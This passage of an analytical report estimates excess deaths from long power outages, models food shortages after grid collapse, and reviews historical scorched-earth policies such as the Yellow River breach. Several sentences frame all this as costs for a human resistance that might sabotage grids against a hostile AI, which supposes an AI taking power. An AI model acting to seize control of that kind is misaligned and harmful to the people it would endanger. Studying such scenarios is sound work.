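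Later research also made the Iraqi data look less reliable. Blacker, Jones and Ali (2003), in *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq*, used UNICEF's 1999 surveys and found that deaths under five rose from about 63 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 118 in 1991. They estimated between 380,000 and 480,000 excess deaths from 1991 to 1998. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites another team's estimate of no more than 68,000 from 1991 to 1996, and the two missing years can't explain a gap that large. After the government fell in 2003, new surveys found no sign of a huge and lasting rise in child deaths, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the government had rigged the 1999 data.

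That finding mostly weakens the claims about the sanctions years. A sharp rise in child deaths confined to 1991 could still be real, and Ascherio's survey did not depend on the 1999 data. But the survey relied on families' memories in a country whose government had an obvious interest in the result, so its figure of 46,900 is best treated as a sign that many thousands of children died.

### Cuba in 2026

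Cuba should eventually provide better evidence about a long power crisis without a hurricane or bombing. In July 2026 the island had its third nationwide blackout of the year, under a US fuel blockade, according to CBS News' *Cuba slowly getting power back after third nationwide blackout in 6 months* (2026). Even between these blackouts, outages could last more than 20 hours.

The figures available so far describe a health system in trouble but do not count deaths from the outages. *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health* (Rodríguez, 2026) relays a report by Cuban state media that survival among children with cancer had fallen from 85% to 65% since January, and that treatment had been disrupted for nearly 3,000 dialysis patients. The Cuban government wants the blockade lifted, so it has a strong incentive to publicise its effects. The cancer figure is also hard to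 interpret, because doctors normally measure survival over years and this change supposedly took five months.

Cuba's latest infant mortality rate can't show what the blockade did, because it is for 2025, before the blockade began. The health ministry reported 9.9 infant deaths per 1,000 live births, up from 7.1, and the UN's health agency pointed to blackouts and shortages, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba's Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026). Briotti's *Nella Cuba senza elettricità i bambini muoiono* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, used the same 9.9 in June 2026 when he called on the United States to lift its sanctions, and said that infant mortality had doubled. A rise from 7.1 to 9.9 is about 40%, so he must have been comparing 9.9 with an earlier year. The increase does fit with Cuba's blackouts, which were already frequent before 2026.

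### The outage death rate

These outages lasted from ten hours to most of a year and affected very different numbers of people. To compare them, this report uses an outage death rate, which is the number of excess deaths per 100,000 people per day without power.

In Spain, 167 deaths among about 45 million people is 0.37 per 100,000. The outage lasted ten hours, or 0.42 of a day, so the rate was about 0.9 deaths per 100,000 people per day. In Puerto Rico, 2,975 deaths among 3.3 million people is 90 per 100,000, or about 1.1 per day over 84 days. In Texas, 69% of people on the main grid lost power for an average of 42 hours, according to the University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*. That grid serves some 27 million people, so about 18.6 million lost power, and the rate was about 2.2 deaths per 100,000 of them per day.

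| Outage | Excess deaths (95% range) | People without power | Time without power | Deaths per 100,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 2025, over three days | 167 (28 to 300) | 45 million | 10 hours | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.6) |
| Spain 2025, over a week | 72 (−202 to 319) | 45 million | 10 hours | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.7) |
| Portugal 2025, over three days | 6 (−65 to 73) | 10 million | 10 hours | 0.1 (−1.6 to 1.8) |
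| New York 2003 | about 90 | 8 million | about a day | 1.1 |
| Tokyo area 2019 | 11% rise (2% to 22%) | unclear | varied | not calculable |
| Texas 2021 | 702 (426 to 978) | 18.6 million | 42 hours on average | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.0) |
| Puerto Rico 2017, ignoring emigration | about 1,200 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 0.4 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, allowing for emigration | 2,975 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 1.1 |
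| Puerto Rico 2017, household survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 1.7 (0.3 to 3.1) |
| Iraq 1991 | over 46,900 children under five | unclear | unclear | not calculable |
| Cuba 2026 | no count | whole country at times | repeated outages | not calculable |

In a city of a million people with Spain's death rate, about 26 people die on an ordinary day, and a rate of 1 would mean ten more deaths a day. Spain and Puerto Rico had similar rates even though one outage lasted 200 times as long as the other, but that may well be chance, so the rate may not be constant across outages.

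The two numbers measure different things. Puerto Rico's includes deaths from the storm damage, which would have happened even with the power on, and Spain had no storm. Spain's includes people who may have died only days earlier than they otherwise would have, and over the full week its rate falls to 0.4 and could be zero. Scaling the deaths from a ten-hour outage up to a full day also assumes that the next 14 hours would have been as deadly as the first ten. They might have been deadlier as batteries and generators ran down, or less deadly if the frailest people had already died.

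The outage durations are also uncertain. Many Spaniards had power back well before ten hours had passed, and if the average outage was five hours, the Spanish rate doubles to 1.8. In Puerto Rico, the survey counted days without power only through the end of 2017, when many homes still had no power. Full restoration took almost 11 months, according to *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system* (Rodríguez-Madera, Varas-Díaz and colleagues, 2021). The 2,975 deaths include some from 2018, so the true average outage would be longer than 84 days and the rate lower than 1.1.

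The Portuguese result is only weak evidence against the Spanish one. If the blackout had been as deadly in Portugal as in Spain, it would have caused about 37 deaths there, well within the Portuguese interval. Portugal's population is too small for deaths from a ten-hour outage to show up clearly. Combining the two countries lowers the rate to about 0.8.

The table therefore supports only a rough estimate. Where researchers found a clear rise in deaths, their central estimates range from about 0.4 to 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people per day, with the highest in freezing weather. The Swiss planners assumed a much higher rate of about 6, based on 320 deaths among 2.5 million people over two days. They may have been too pessimistic, or they may have included deaths, such as those from road accidents, that real outages cause less often than planners fear. The table doesn't show whether the rate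 would rise or fall in the fourth month of an outage, because the Puerto Rican figure is an average over a period when power was steadily returning.

### Help from outside

The main limit of this evidence is that every place got help from somewhere that still had power, though sanctions and a blockade restricted what reached Iraq and Cuba. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Two-thirds of the districts in the Japanese study never lost power, and almost a third of Texans on the main grid kept theirs.

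The effect of such help is clearest among Puerto Rico's dialysis patients, who were likely to be among the first to die without it. One month after Maria, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had grid power, and dialysis clinics were short of generator fuel and clean water. Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues studied 11,652 patients treated between 2012 and 2020 and found no increase in mortality after the hurricane, though they had expected one. The number of patients receiving dialysis on the island fell by about 9%, and the share who later got treatment elsewhere rose from about 7% to 13%. Most of those who left went to Florida and other mainland states. For those who stayed, some clinics brought in generators, water filters and medical supplies from the mainland, and the federal government had made kidney patients a top priority.

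Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues credit better disaster planning. They are probably right, but the plans relied on working clinics a flight away. If the mainland had also lost power, the patients would have had nowhere to go, and most people whose kidneys have failed die within a few weeks without dialysis. Sabotage across whole continents would put all dialysis patients there in that position, and none of the rates in the table comes from an outage like that.

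## How many would die if the power stayed off for a year?

No modern country has gone a year with almost no electricity and no outside help, so estimates of the death toll come from expert testimony and models of the food supply. The best-known estimate is that up to 90% of Americans would die.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The figure grew out of concern about a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. William Graham, chairman of a commission Congress had set up to study the threat, testified to the House Armed Services Committee in July 2008. At the hearing, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which Bartlett had read before publication. In the novel, a HEMP shuts down the country's infrastructure, and a year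 later 90% of the population is dead. Bartlett asked whether that was realistic. Graham said it was in the right range, because he thought a basically rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

By 2015, witnesses were giving Congress the number without mentioning the novel. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told a House hearing that May that starvation, disease and societal collapse could kill up to 90% of Americans. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, one of two-thirds dead within a year or so and one of 90%. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, he said the commission's 2008 report covered this briefly. But the passage from that report in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) warns only that "many people will die" in cities and suburbs for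 lack of basic necessities, and gives no number.

That assessment reviewed the published research and testimony and found no published model or primary source for the 90% figure. It notes that Graham gave no estimate of deaths when he testified, but it cites his 2004 appearance and does not mention the exchange with Bartlett. If that exchange is the origin, the number came from a novel, and its only support was a rough guess about the size of a rural population. The review also argues that the grid is badly protected and that the country should plan for a long collapse, so it can't be dismissed as the work of sceptics.

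People who repeat the figure argue that the country could not feed itself without electricity. Nearly 40% of Americans lived on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Those few feed everybody else with machines, fertiliser and pumped water, all of which depend on electricity directly or through the fuel supply. Lowell Wood, a physicist who testified alongside Graham in 2004, pointed out that the country no longer has the horses and mules that pulled its farm equipment in the 1880s. If electricity and fuel were cut off for long, he said, Americans would miss the harvest and starve the following winter.

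According to the commission, people die after three or four days without water. They can survive one or two months without food, but they have trouble thinking after five days without eating and are incapacitated after two weeks. A family that waited in the city until its food ran out might be too weak to walk to a farm, let alone work on one. Regional warehouses typically hold about 30 days' worth of perishable food, most of which would spoil without refrigeration.

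All this makes mass starvation plausible, but it doesn't establish how many would die. Graham treats the number of people who once lived in a rural America as the limit of what its land could feed, but a population can be smaller than its land could support. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues calculate in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016) that North America, farming at preindustrial yields, would still produce about 5,500 kilocalories a day for each of its present inhabitants, who need roughly 2,100. If 90% of Americans died, then, the land's capacity would not be the cause. But farmers could not reach even preindustrial yields straight away, because they would lack the tools and the animals, and most of the new labourers would never have farmed by hand. Millions of people could die while those labourers learned.

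In the novel, most modern cars and lorries also stop working, but vehicles suffered only minor damage in the commission's own tests. This difference matters a great deal if survival depends on moving food.

### What decides how long the power stays off

An outage lasts until engineers have restarted or replaced every part the system needs. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid and left six million people without electricity, but only for about nine hours. Safety devices had disconnected the system before the storm could do much damage, so most of the equipment was ready to use again.

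Recovery takes far longer if the equipment is ruined, because manufacturers build most large transformers to order. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* puts the wait at 12 to 24 months for one made in the United States and nearly three years for one from abroad. A single unit can cost more than $10 million, too much for companies to keep many spares. The estimated waits date from 2019 and assume that few other customers are ordering at the same time.

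After a large disaster, the queue for replacement transformers could delay recovery more than the time it takes to build each one. The review cites a simulation in which a solar storm as strong as one in May 1921 damages or destroys more than 300 American transformers and leaves 130 million people without power. Factories worldwide make fewer than 100 such transformers a year, according to the review. At that rate, 300 replacements would take at least three years, even if the United States bought every one. The US National Academy of Sciences published an estimate, based on the same simulation, that full recovery would take four to ten years. Many places would have some electricity long before then, because engineers could move surviving equipment and run small local grids.

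Experts disagree about whether a storm or a HEMP would do this much damage. The American grid industry's standards body concluded in 2012 that solar storms would cause only temporary instability, while a 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. Studies of HEMP differ as much, and the 2019 review concludes that people mostly choose between them according to which institution they trust. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a paper on the economics of rare catastrophes, describes the same split over solar storms but says the economic harm from a long outage is beyond dispute.

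This disagreement is about how much equipment would fail, not how long it would take to replace, which a resistance would need to know before it destroyed anything. If the resistance only shut systems down, people could hope to restart them within days, but if it destroyed them, people would have to wait for factories elsewhere to build replacements. Puerto Rico needed almost 11 months to restore power even with the mainland's factories and crews available. In a worldwide outage, the factories would have no electricity either, so the outage could well last more than a year.

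### A year at the death rates seen so far

Suppose a year-long outage caused excess deaths at about the rate seen in real outages, roughly one per 100,000 people per day. Over 365 days that comes to 365 deaths per 100,000, or about 0.4% of the population. The table applies this rate to a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States. It also includes the lowest and highest central estimates from real outages with a clear rise in deaths, and the rate needed to kill 90% of the population in a year.

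| Excess deaths per 100,000 people per day | Share of population after a year | Deaths among 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15% | 0.5 million |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2 million |
| 2.2 | 0.8% | 2.7 million |
| 247 | 90% | 306 million |

The 0.4% estimate is almost certainly far too low. About two million Americans have type 1 diabetes and more than half a million are on dialysis. If nobody could make or deliver insulin and dialysis clinics stayed shut, nearly all of them would die within months. They make up about 0.7% of the population, so their deaths alone would exceed the estimate, without counting anyone who starved.

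Starvation is the larger omission. The death rates measured in Spain, Texas and Puerto Rico include very few deaths from hunger because food kept arriving. Deaths from hunger also don't occur at a steady daily rate, since few people starve while stored food lasts, and then a great many may die within weeks.

The 90% figure, by contrast, is too high, because it assumes that food stops coming and that people fail to organise any substitute for a whole year. The lower figure leaves out hunger, and this difference is the main reason the two differ by a factor of about 250.

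### What models of the food supply find

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) made what they call the first attempt to quantify how food runs short as an outage goes on. Their system-dynamics model calculates step by step how quantities such as fuel and food change as they affect one another. It links the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce, so a failure in one can spread to the others.

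They tested the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, and it reproduced the effects on food reasonably well. Chatham House's *Reforming Venezuela's electricity sector* (2021) describes a system in long decline, with blackouts that worsened steadily from 2010 until one lasted a week. Venezuela is a useful but unusual test because its people had years of practice at living with blackouts, and most Americans have not had that practice. A week is also too short to show whether the model would still be accurate in the ninth month of an outage.

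Blouin and colleagues then simulated two disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, which recovers within weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but there is probably still enough for everyone if people share it fairly. In the second, a HEMP hits most of the continental United States, the grid loses about 60% of its capacity, and recovery takes a year. This could bring famine, because the food available falls below half of normal if recovery is slow. A total loss of electricity would presumably be worse. Conditions in the hardest-hit cities would presumably also be worse than these results suggest, because the model uses national totals.

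A year-long outage also affects the next harvest. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall after a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, their term for a worldwide, lasting failure of electricity and the industry that needs it. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers divided the world's farmland into small squares and recorded each square's yield, climate and soil, along with its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

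ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a recorded condition, and each b is the strength of its effect, estimated from the data. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation and losing fertiliser would each cut a yield by 40%, losing both leaves 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the original harvest, rather than the 20% that would remain if the losses added.

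To simulate the disaster, the researchers reduced the inputs and recalculated yields. Irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops at once. In the first year, farmers still have their machines, fuel from existing stocks, and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide. From the second year they have none of these, and their only nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks are gone |
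|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields would fall most where farming is most industrial. Once stocks ran out, yields would drop by about 48% in North America and Oceania and about 26% in Africa, and parts of central Europe could lose 75%.

Moersdorf and colleagues think, with good reason, that the real losses would probably be larger. They assume that a field which suddenly loses its fertiliser and tractors will perform like one that never had them. But farmers who have always worked without tractors already own hand tools and know how to use them. The model also leaves out seed. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy new each year, and there may not be enough traditional seed to replace it. Oddly, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers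 attribute to possible problems in the data.

The first-year figures also depend on who gets the diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that above-ground stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and that farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. They therefore assume that farms can run normally for a year, leaving the petrol for essential transport. But most heavy lorries and large generators burn diesel, so hospitals, waterworks and food deliveries would compete with farms for it.

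Cole and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, that yields would fall by 60% to their preindustrial level, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that conventional farming could meet 115% of human needs if people stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel, and halved food waste. Cattle would pull ploughs and eat crop residues. The world has one head of cattle for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, whereas a preindustrial draft animal typically worked about 7.4 hectares, so there might be enough cattle even if they work poorly. People would plant more beans and peas to restore nitrogen to the soil, and burn wood from landfills to make a potassium-rich fertiliser. The study covers what is technically possible and leaves economics and politics for later.

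David Denkenberger co-wrote all three studies. He and several of his co-authors work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes preparation for such catastrophes. The studies' results are consistent partly because the same people supplied many of the assumptions, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### Would there be enough food in the world?

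The second illustration compares the lost harvest with the crops people now use for purposes other than food. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world produces about 3.8 billion tonnes of food a year, measured dry, and that people eat about 1.5 billion tonnes of it. About 35% of production, or 1.3 billion tonnes, goes to waste after the harvest. That leaves roughly one billion tonnes, about a quarter of the total, most of which presumably goes to animal feed and biofuel.

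If production of every crop fell as much as that of the four staples once stocks were gone, the world would lose 35% to 48% of its crop production, or 1.3 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Ending the use of crops for feed and fuel would make up for half to three-quarters of the loss. People would have to cover the rest by wasting less. The table shows how much food would be left if nobody fed crops to animals or made fuel from them.

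| Fall in production | Food left with today's waste (billion tonnes) | Food left with half the waste (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 48% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.3 |

People eat about 1.5 billion tonnes, so a 35% fall leaves enough whether or not they waste less than they do now. After a 48% fall, there is enough only if they waste much less. After a 60% fall, there is too little even then, which conflicts with the 115% that Cole and colleagues report. Their paper doesn't show how that figure follows from its inputs. People eat more than they need, which may explain some of the gap, but the margin looks thinner than 115% suggests.

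Waste could rise or fall. Hungry people throw little away, and Cole and colleagues expect careful harvesting by hand to lose less grain than machines do, but food rots when it can't be moved or refrigerated. The illustration is also crude because its inputs are about a decade old and it counts all feed as lost to people, even though some of it comes back as meat and milk. It still shows that a year without industry would leave the world with close to enough food, so the number of deaths would depend heavily on who got it.

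In the first months people would mostly eat food that farmers had already harvested. Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's food reserves at only four to seven months. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that American stocks would last 21 to 22 months if the disaster came in September, just before the main harvest, when they are lowest, and almost 70 months if it came in December. Richards models a disaster that kills all crops but leaves infrastructure undamaged, so Americans could still move, process and ration their food. He also assumes that they would eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste far less, and give no edible crops to livestock.

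The 21-month figure and the commission's 30-day figure differ because they cover different food. The commission counted perishable food in regional warehouses, while Richards counts all stored crops, most of them maize and soybeans that Americans usually feed to animals or process in factories. A family in Chicago could therefore starve even with enough maize nearby to keep the whole city alive.

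### Who would get the food

A government that controlled some diesel and a few thousand lorries could prevent a great deal of starvation by delivering grain. A kilogram of dry grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories, so a city of a million people could live on about 600 tonnes a day. That would fill 24 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each, whereas the city's water would take about 600 tanker loads a day. The diet would be very poor, and people would need fuel and clean water to cook the grain.

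It would also need enough authority to take the grain. Farmers would have to hand over their stocks even though money might be worthless, and stop feeding their animals within weeks, before the animals ate food that people needed. Cole and colleagues assume farmers would quickly slaughter most livestock and dry the meat over fires. Richards expects Americans would preserve only about 30% of the calories in their livestock, even with infrastructure intact. Every month of delay would use up food counted as available in the models.

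It is uncertain whether people would cooperate. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites research suggesting that a severe blackout would set off panic buying of petrol, bottled water and food. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, doubts that it would lead to the mass rioting many people fear, citing American hurricanes. That evidence is reassuring about the first weeks, but people who have lived through a hurricane can stay calm and wait because they know help is on its way. Nobody could promise them help in the sixth month of a continent-wide outage.

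Fair sharing would save the most lives when the shortage is moderate. If a country had 85% of the food it needed, equal shares would leave everyone hungry but most people alive, while unequal shares could starve millions. If it had only half and divided it equally for a year, almost everybody could die. Blouin and colleagues found that fair sharing could prevent famine in outages lasting weeks or months, but this may not hold for longer ones.

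Help from abroad matters most to countries that can't feed themselves. The table gives Cole and colleagues' estimates of how much food each continent would produce at preindustrial yields and how long its stored food would last.

| Continent | Kilocalories per person per day | Months of stored food |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 |
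| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 |

Cole and colleagues propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, in wind-powered ships. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *non food needs if industry is disabled*, judged such a migration feasible, and also found that nearly everyone's needs for water, shelter and medicine could be met at first. The migration is very hard to believe as a plan for the first year, because somebody would have to build or convert the ships while people in Africa had less than two months of food in store, and the receiving countries would have to admit hundreds of millions of people. Cole and colleagues think that other food sources would probably make the migration unnecessary.

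The 440 million people Cole and colleagues would move are those whom Europe and Africa could not feed from their own land if neither food nor people crossed the oceans. That was about 6% of the world's population in 2016, and it is the closest figure to a global death estimate in this research. It could easily be too low, since it is based on food being shared perfectly across each continent. It could also be too high for Europe. Cole and colleagues' figures imply that European yields would fall by about 86%, while Moersdorf and colleagues expect an average fall of about 44%, which might let Europe feed itself. The two studies agree fairly well about Africa.

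In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled food imports using Moersdorf's estimates of yields once stocks are gone. In the model, most countries lost between 25% and 50% of their imports. The model reduces each country's exports in proportion to its harvest, so a country that loses 40% of its wheat cuts its wheat exports by 40%. But a government whose people were going hungry might stop exports altogether, and Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one export ban could set off others. The model also leaves out possible shortages of fuel for ships and power for ports. The true losses would therefore probably be larger, and poor countries would suffer most. As ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out, famines often happen because the people who most need food can't get it, for financial or political reasons, even when enough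 exists.

### Could it lead to human extinction?

None of this research predicts that losing electricity would cause human extinction. Even if the 90% claim were right, about 34 million Americans would be alive after a year. Moersdorf and colleagues call the scenario the largest threat to food security that modern civilisation has faced, which is far less severe than extinction. Cole and colleagues go furthest, warning that civilisation could collapse and that humanity "might not recover". They don't explain why recovery would fail, and people could live for a very long time without rebuilding industry.

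Moersdorf's results also give a reason to expect survivors. Farms that use little fertiliser, pesticide or machinery today would lose little of their harvest, and millions of people already live on such farms, many of them in Africa. They would suffer from losing medicine and trade, and perhaps from hungry people arriving from the cities. But they would still know how to grow food, and most would still have the seeds, tools and animals to do it.

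## What did scorched-earth policies cost the people they were meant to defend?

A resistance that sabotaged a power grid would be deliberately causing a blackout among its own people, whereas most blackouts result from accidents, storms or enemy bombs. Some governments have similarly used scorched-earth policies on their own territory to stop an invader, including Portugal in 1810, China in 1938 and the Soviet Union in 1941. Hitler ordered the same for Germany in March 1945, but many of those who had to carry out the order obstructed it.

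The leaders in these cases faced much the same choice as a resistance to an AI would. They had to decide, sometimes within days, how much of what their people lived on to destroy, without knowing whether it would work. The comparison is imperfect, partly because an invading army, unlike an AI, needs food.

### Portugal, 1810 and 1811

In 1809 Viscount Wellington, who commanded the British army in Portugal, began preparing for another French invasion. His plan relied on the Lines of Torres Vedras, a chain of forts north of Lisbon that blocked the land approach to the capital, which British ships could supply by sea. French armies fed themselves largely by taking food from the places they marched through, so Wellington wanted them to find none north of the Lines. People there had to leave their farms and destroy any food they could not carry, according to *Lines of Torres Vedras*.

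The Portuguese at least knew what was coming, because the plan needed them to do much of the destroying, but they had little say in it. The royal court had moved to Brazil, leaving a council of governors in Lisbon. One governor, Principal Sousa, opposed the plan because of the losses it would cause, and Wellington came to blame him for most of what went wrong in the campaign. The Portuguese historian António José Telo argues that British strategy aimed to wear down Napoleon's armies, not to protect the population or even to expel the French quickly. If he is right, Portuguese farmers were giving up their food for a much wider war.

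The scorched-earth policy worked militarily. Marshal Masséna's army could not get past the Lines, ran short of food and fodder, and began to retreat on the night of 14 November 1810. *The Peninsular War guerrilla and its antecedents* (2019) notes that the Portuguese had defeated a Spanish invasion in 1762 in a similar way, by combining scorched earth with irregular resistance.

But Masséna retreated only as far as Santarém at first, and his army did not leave Portugal until March 1811. For four months, hungry soldiers searched the surrounding country for food that its owners had hidden or failed to destroy. Histories of the war often put the number of Portuguese who died at 40,000 or 50,000, about 1.5% of a population of roughly three million, but these are loose estimates. It is also hard to say how many people starved because the Portuguese had destroyed food and how many because the French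 had taken it.

The alliance survived the policy. Portuguese troops kept fighting under Wellington until 1814, and French looting had given them their own reasons to do so. In early October 1810, French soldiers spent three days sacking the city of Coimbra, which Wellington's army had left undefended.

### The Yellow River, 1938

In June 1938 a Japanese army was approaching the railway junction of Zhengzhou. From there it could have reached Wuhan within days, where China's Nationalist government had its seat. Chinese officers suggested breaking the dikes of the Yellow River to flood the land in the army's path. Their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, approved the plan and telephoned commanders to make sure they obeyed. The river broke through at Huayuankou on 9 June, when the Japanese were less than 50 kilometres away.

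Muscolino's *Yellow River flood, 1938-47* describes the decision to breach the dikes as an act of desperation. A German adviser had already recommended flooding in 1935, and the government had included it in its defence plan for 1937. The Nationalists could have used those three years to plan how to move or feed the people living below the dikes.

The Nationalists warned only people close to the breach, because they feared that the Japanese would hear of the plan and advance faster. This secrecy probably led to many deaths, since the flood spread at about 16 kilometres a day, slowly enough for people further away to escape if they had known. Even those who knew hesitated to leave, because the wheat was ripe or newly cut.

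The most commonly cited death toll, 893,303, comes from a 1948 Chinese study that covers 44 counties in three provinces. The shares below are for those counties only.

| Province | Farmland flooded | People displaced | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | 32% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| Anhui | 49% | 28% | 4.5% |
| Jiangsu | 14% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| All three | 35% | 20.1% | 4.6% |

The last column looks suspicious because the flood displaced people in Anhui at five times the rate in Jiangsu, yet supposedly killed the same share of the population in both. The investigators may have had no proper count for some areas and applied a standard death rate instead. Critics have objected that the study does not explain its method and that its figure for Anhui is an approximation.

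Two later Chinese researchers, Wang Zhibin and Bi Chunfu, estimated the total at 400,000 to 500,000, or 2.1% to 2.6% of the same population. Politics has also influenced which number writers use. Communist estimates from the 1950s were close to the lower range, but later Communist writers generally preferred the higher figure, which made the Nationalists look worse.

Estimates of how many people drowned range from 30,000 to 89,000. Even using the highest of these and the lowest estimate of total deaths, hunger and disease caused more than three-quarters of the deaths. Some of those victims might have died without the flood, because war and famine also struck Henan while the land was still underwater.

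The flood killed so many people partly because it lasted almost nine years. Soldiers had opened the dike within days, but nobody could close it during the war. New dikes broke dozens of times, and a repair effort in 1943 fell short because the province was starving. Tens of thousands of labourers, with help from the United Nations, finally returned the river to its old course in March 1947. Over the whole period, the estimates average between 0.6 and 1.4 deaths per 100,000 people per day, similar to the rates in modern power cuts. Floods and blackouts kill in different ways, so the similarity may mean little. But duration matters for a resistance, because a daily rate that looks tolerable for a week can kill one person in 20 if nobody can repair the damage for years.

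Historians disagree about what the Nationalists gained. The flood stopped the Japanese from reaching Zhengzhou, but they attacked along the Yangzi River instead and took Wuhan in October. Dutch (2009), in *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*, calls the breach only marginally successful militarily. The argument for it is that the four months before Wuhan fell allowed the government to move inland to Chongqing and continue the war, when it might otherwise have had to surrender. The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) accepts that this may justify the breach militarily. Some historians go further and credit the flood with keeping the Japanese out of the north-west, through which Soviet supplies arrived.

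The delay was valuable mainly because the government had somewhere to go and did not have to wait in Wuhan for the Japanese to arrive by river.

Throughout the war, the Nationalists blamed Japanese bombing for the flood, apparently because they expected the truth to damage them. Chinese newspapers repeated the claim. When the facts came out after 1945, the government began to describe the victims, who had never consented, as having sacrificed themselves for the nation.

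Relief work made matters worse. Muscolino quotes a 1940 official report that found local headmen had embezzled the wages of flood victims working on the new dikes. Households with no able-bodied man had to pay for a substitute, and some sold their children to cover the debt. The Communists recruited among the survivors, and by the 1940s the flooded area had become one of their main guerrilla bases. The Nationalists lost the civil war in 1949 for many reasons, so we can't say how much the flood contributed.

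### The Soviet retreat, 1941

Stalin announced a scorched-earth policy on 3 July 1941, less than two weeks after Germany invaded. Soviet citizens and soldiers were to leave the enemy no grain, fuel, livestock or railway engines. On 17 August he signed a secret order to destroy the hydroelectric dam across the Dnieper at Zaporizhzhia, according to JMHUM's *The Dnipro Hydroelectric Power Plant was blown up by Soviet troops*. A unit of the secret police blew up the dam the following evening.

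After the USSR blew up the Dnipro dam in 1941, the water downstream rose by as much as five metres and flooded whole villages, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories*. People in the flood's path and much of the Red Army reportedly had no warning. Babel's *In 1941 USSR blew up the Dnipro HPP dam* recounts that Soviet soldiers were crossing the dam when it exploded, and that the flood caught other Soviet units downriver.

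Nobody knows how many people died. Volodymyr Linikov, a historian quoted in RFE/RL's *Waters Of War, Echoes Of History*, thinks the number was probably in the thousands. Engelsberg Ideas gives a range from thousands to tens of thousands, and Babel gives 20,000 to 100,000, including soldiers. These estimates are too far apart to rest on a reliable count, so any figure for the share of the population killed would be a guess. It is reasonable to believe that thousands died, but 100,000 would need much better evidence than anyone has offered.

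It is doubtful whether the Soviets needed to destroy the dam when they did. JMHUM argues that the Germans had no advantage in that area and that the main Soviet forces had crossed the river in a general panic. The Germans did not capture the eastern part of the city until October, which gave the Soviets some weeks to move machinery out of its factories. But the Germans had the power station working again by the following summer, and they wrecked it when they retreated.

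The wider policy may well have killed more people than the flood, because most of the population stayed behind when the army left. They faced the winter without the food and fuel that the retreating authorities had removed or burned. The German occupiers then took much of what remained and deliberately let Soviet cities go hungry. People who starved in Kharkiv that winter were mainly victims of German policy, but earlier Soviet destruction may have left less to eat, and there is no good way to divide the deaths between the two.

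German brutality also makes it hard to tell how the scorched-earth policy affected loyalty. It gave people a powerful reason to support the Soviet side whatever Stalin had done to their villages, and they could not safely have complained about him anyway. The Soviet state's survival is therefore poor evidence that its people accepted the policy.

### The German order of March 1945

By March 1945 Germany was losing on every front, and American troops had crossed the Rhine. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, contains the text of the order, which was later named after the Roman emperor who, according to legend, burned his own capital. The army was to destroy transport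 and communications, and the Nazi Party's regional leaders, the Gauleiter, were to destroy industry and supplies. A harsh order to evacuate the population soon followed.

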